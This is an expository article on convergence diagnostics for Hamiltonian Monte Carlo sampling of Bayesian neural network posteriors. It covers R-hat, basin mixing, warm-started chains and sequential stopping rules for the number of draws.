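In the study, R-hat for the class probabilities on the test data was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and for about 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The study's formula for R-hat omits the square root, so its 1.1 corresponds to at most about 1.05 on the usual scale, which is still looser than a threshold of 1.01. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images with ten probabilities each, so the remaining 9% is about 9,000 probabilities. One chain agreed with the other two on 94% of the labels.

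Most individual weights also had a small R-hat, but some had very large ones, so the chains failed to mix in some directions. Hoffman, a co-author of the paper, points out in the forum thread that the predictions would have mixed well everywhere if reordering of units were the only obstacle, and they did not quite do so. He is also unsure that anyone has drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network.

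Critics have objected that good agreement between predictions does not show that the chains covered the posterior. Many weight settings compute the same function, and a region with more such settings has more posterior mass. In this view, the chains may have jumped quickly between basins but spent too much time in small ones, where solutions generalise poorly, and too little in large ones.

The objection is right that agreement does not establish coverage, but the proposed mechanism cannot be correct for this sampler. HMC with an accept/reject step leaves the posterior unchanged, and in equilibrium as much probability flows from basin A to basin B as flows back:

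(mass of A) · (rate of leaving A for B) = (mass of B) · (rate of leaving B for A)

If B has nine times the mass of A, the chain leaves A at nine times the rate it leaves B, so its visits to B last nine times as long on average. Frequent jumps only bring the time shares to their correct values sooner. A sampler with a biased limit, such as SGLD with large steps, could jump rapidly and still give the wrong shares. For corrected HMC, the complaint must be that the chains cross between basins too rarely.

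The large R-hat values for some weights are consistent with rare crossings but do not establish them, because symmetric copies of the same solution would also produce large values. The HMC samples predicted better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent on clean test sets and worse only on corrupted data, contrary to the objection's premise that they predicted worse.

### How chains can agree and be wrong

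Suppose a posterior has two basins that compute different functions. Basin A holds 10% of the mass and B holds 90%, but a chain started at random ends up in A 95% of the time, because A occupies far more of the prior. A chain takes a million steps on average to leave A and, by the balance equation, nine million to leave B. The user runs four chains of 10,000 steps.

Each chain starts in basin A and stays there with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The probability that all four chains do this is 0.78. In that case, every chain samples the same basin accurately, and R-hat is about 1 for both the weights and the predictions.

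For a test image that shows either a cat or a dog, networks in A give "cat" a probability of 0.4 on average, and networks in B give it 0.8. The correct posterior average is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76, but averaging over the four chains gives 0.4, so the predicted label is "dog" instead of "cat".

Running more chains makes the problem easier to detect. With 100 chains, the probability that none starts in B is only 0.6%. But pooling their samples gives B a weight of about 5% instead of 90%, so the pooled probability of "cat" is 0.42. The proportion of chains in each basin depends on the starting procedure, and only crossings between the basins can correct it. The same failure occurred in an actual network in the teacher–student experiments where HMC got stuck on a plateau.

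A few tests do not rely on agreement between chains. An exact posterior is the same whether the user supplies the data all at once or in two batches, with the posterior from the first batch as the prior for the second. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* (2025) tested several common methods against this and related properties, on synthetic regression and image classification. SGLD, the Laplace approximation and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by optimisation, all failed to update consistently and lost information from earlier data. A sampler could pass such tests and still be wrong, but a method that fails them is not doing exact Bayesian inference.

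### Optimise first, then sample

Many practitioners accept that they cannot cover the posterior and aim for better predictions instead. Sommer and colleagues start their chains from trained networks because random starts often did poorly in their experiments. Chains on ReLU networks often got stuck almost immediately, and HMC with fixed settings beat a linear regression in only 1% of experiments, though a self-tuning version did much better on tanh networks.

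They therefore trained several networks in the ordinary way and started one chain from each. On six regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, 1,000 samples from each chain gave a higher predictive density than the ensemble of trained networks alone. A warm-up of 100 steps was enough, compared with 10,000 for the best chains from random starts.

Sommer and colleagues argue that R-hat between chains is the wrong test in this setting, because it penalises useful differences between the chains' predictions. They instead split each chain into four pieces and compute R-hat among the pieces, which measures whether the chain has settled into its own region. Values near or below 1.1 coincided with accurate and well-calibrated predictions. But if all the chains had converged to the full posterior, their predictions would agree up to random error, so persistent disagreement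 means that at least one has not converged to it.

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) shows that convergence is harder to reach on a larger network. It tests samplers that move the weights along smooth paths with random turns, running four chains for each. On a small network, all but one configuration had an R-hat of at most 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 for both monitored quantities. On a medium network, one family of samplers reached the same test error from different optimised starting weights, but with an effective sample size of only 70 to 170. Another family stayed close to whichever optimised weights it started from.

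Sommer and Rügamer recommend this workflow in general, arguing that a single chain that explores one region after another is too inefficient in high dimensions and that users should instead optimise several networks and sample around them in parallel. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. On a regression task with a small network, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 trained networks and took less time. Prediction can still take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network, because every sampled network has to process every new input.

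They also collected results from larger networks:

| Network and weights sampled | Task | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 images | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Imagenette images | Log predictive density | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
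| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 images | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model, 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The baselines are ensembles for the first two networks, a network with weights averaged over training for the third, and ordinary gradient descent for the last. Sampling improved the predicted probabilities much more than the accuracy, and it made the language model slightly worse on English text. Sommer and Rügamer picked these results as examples, so the table does not show how often sampling helps.

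The table also reports only the quality of predictions. A distribution can predict better than an ensemble and still be far from the posterior, and the starting networks still determine how much weight each basin gets. Sommer and Rügamer accept that convergence cannot be guaranteed under realistic budgets, and their stated goal is a better approximation than the alternatives give. They regard a convergence test suited to networks as an open problem, because tests on weights are uninformative and tests on functions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

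### How many draws are enough

One narrower question does have a rigorous answer. Given a distribution q from which one can draw independent networks, Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, showed in October 2026 how to decide when to stop drawing. For each input, the procedure is:

1. Draw a network from q and compute its class probabilities.
2. Update an interval for each class's average probability under q. The intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 95% all of them contain the true averages at every step.
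3. Stop when the lower end of the leading class's interval is above the upper ends of all the others.

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would not allow this, because a user who checks them after every draw has many chances to stop when an interval is wrong. Similar rules stop once every class probability is accurate to within a chosen tolerance, or once it is clear whether any class reaches a given threshold.

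Denoodt and Hess tested the first rule on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a limit of 200 draws per image. The rule used 48.6 draws on average and reached a decision for 89.9% of the images. Its answers matched those of a separate 1,000-draw average 99.8% of the time, counting the undecided images, for which it returned its current best guess. Taking the same number of draws for every image required 136 draws per image to match that rate, and took 2.24 times as long.

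The guarantee covers the random error from averaging finitely many draws, but not the difference between q and the posterior. In the CIFAR-100 test, q was a Laplace approximation with a prior precision of 300,000, so each weight had a standard deviation of at most 0.002. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the exact posterior would spread much more widely in any direction where the loss is flat.

The guarantee also assumes independent draws, while successive states of a Markov chain are correlated. Heavy thinning could make a chain's draws nearly independent, but it would not move the chain to another basin. If the draws for the cat-or-dog image came from the four chains stuck in basin A, the rule would soon stop sampling and certify "dog".
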